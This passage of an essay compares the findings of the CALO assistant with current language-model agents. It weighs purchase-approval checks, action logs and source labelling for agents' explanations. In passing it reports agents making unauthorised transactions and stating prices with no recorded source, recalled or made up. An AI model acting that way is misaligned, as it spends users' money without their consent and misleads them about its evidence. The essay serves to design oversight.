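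Developers also seem to be disclosing less about the underlying models. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers' openness, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Less disclosure leaves outsiders with less information for judging an agent's explanations, though it doesn't make those explanations false.

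### Which CALO findings carry over

CALO's users did not want an assistant to spend money before they could check what it was doing. Some current products provide this check. According to Staufer and colleagues, four of the browser agents asked for approval only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Two others, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to take part once a task had begun.

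The case for checking purchases does not depend on how an agent works, but the best kind of check changes as agents improve. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions. If a mistaken purchase still takes eight hours to undo, but only one purchase in 1,000 is wrong, checking every purchase saves time only if each check takes less than about 29 seconds. An approval screen should therefore show a few facts from the log, such as the vendor, the price and the date of the page. A paragraph of the model's reasoning would take longer to read and might leave out what mattered.

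Like CALO's users, users of language-model agents need to distinguish bad data from bad reasoning, and a log lets them compare what the agent reports with the pages it read. The agent may also state a price that appears nowhere in the log because the model recalled it from training or made it up, a possibility CALO's users rarely had to consider. An interface could mark such statements as having no recorded source.

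Suggested questions like ICEE's may now be useful for showing users which questions an agent can answer from its records. ICEE's menu contained only such questions. People who use chatbots, unlike CALO's users, already know that they can ask anything, but a chatbot usually produces an answer whether or not it has evidence for one. An agent could suggest "Which pages did you open?" and answer it from the log. It could also label its answer to "Why did you choose this laptop?" as the model's own account.

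Other CALO findings are weaker evidence about language-model agents. SRI staff working through scripted tasks on a buggy prototype may have had different priorities from people who choose an assistant for their own work. Their level of trust in CALO also can't be used to predict trust in a commercial product.

The biggest difference may be how much users trust the assistant at the start. CALO's users were suspicious even of results that looked reasonable, whereas many people in He and colleagues' experiment trusted flawed plans. Showing sources can remove a suspicious user's unnecessary doubt, but a user who already trusts a fluent assistant needs sources to notice when an answer is wrong, and may never open them. If a price is two years old, a developer could show its date beside the button that approves the order, so that the user sees it without asking.
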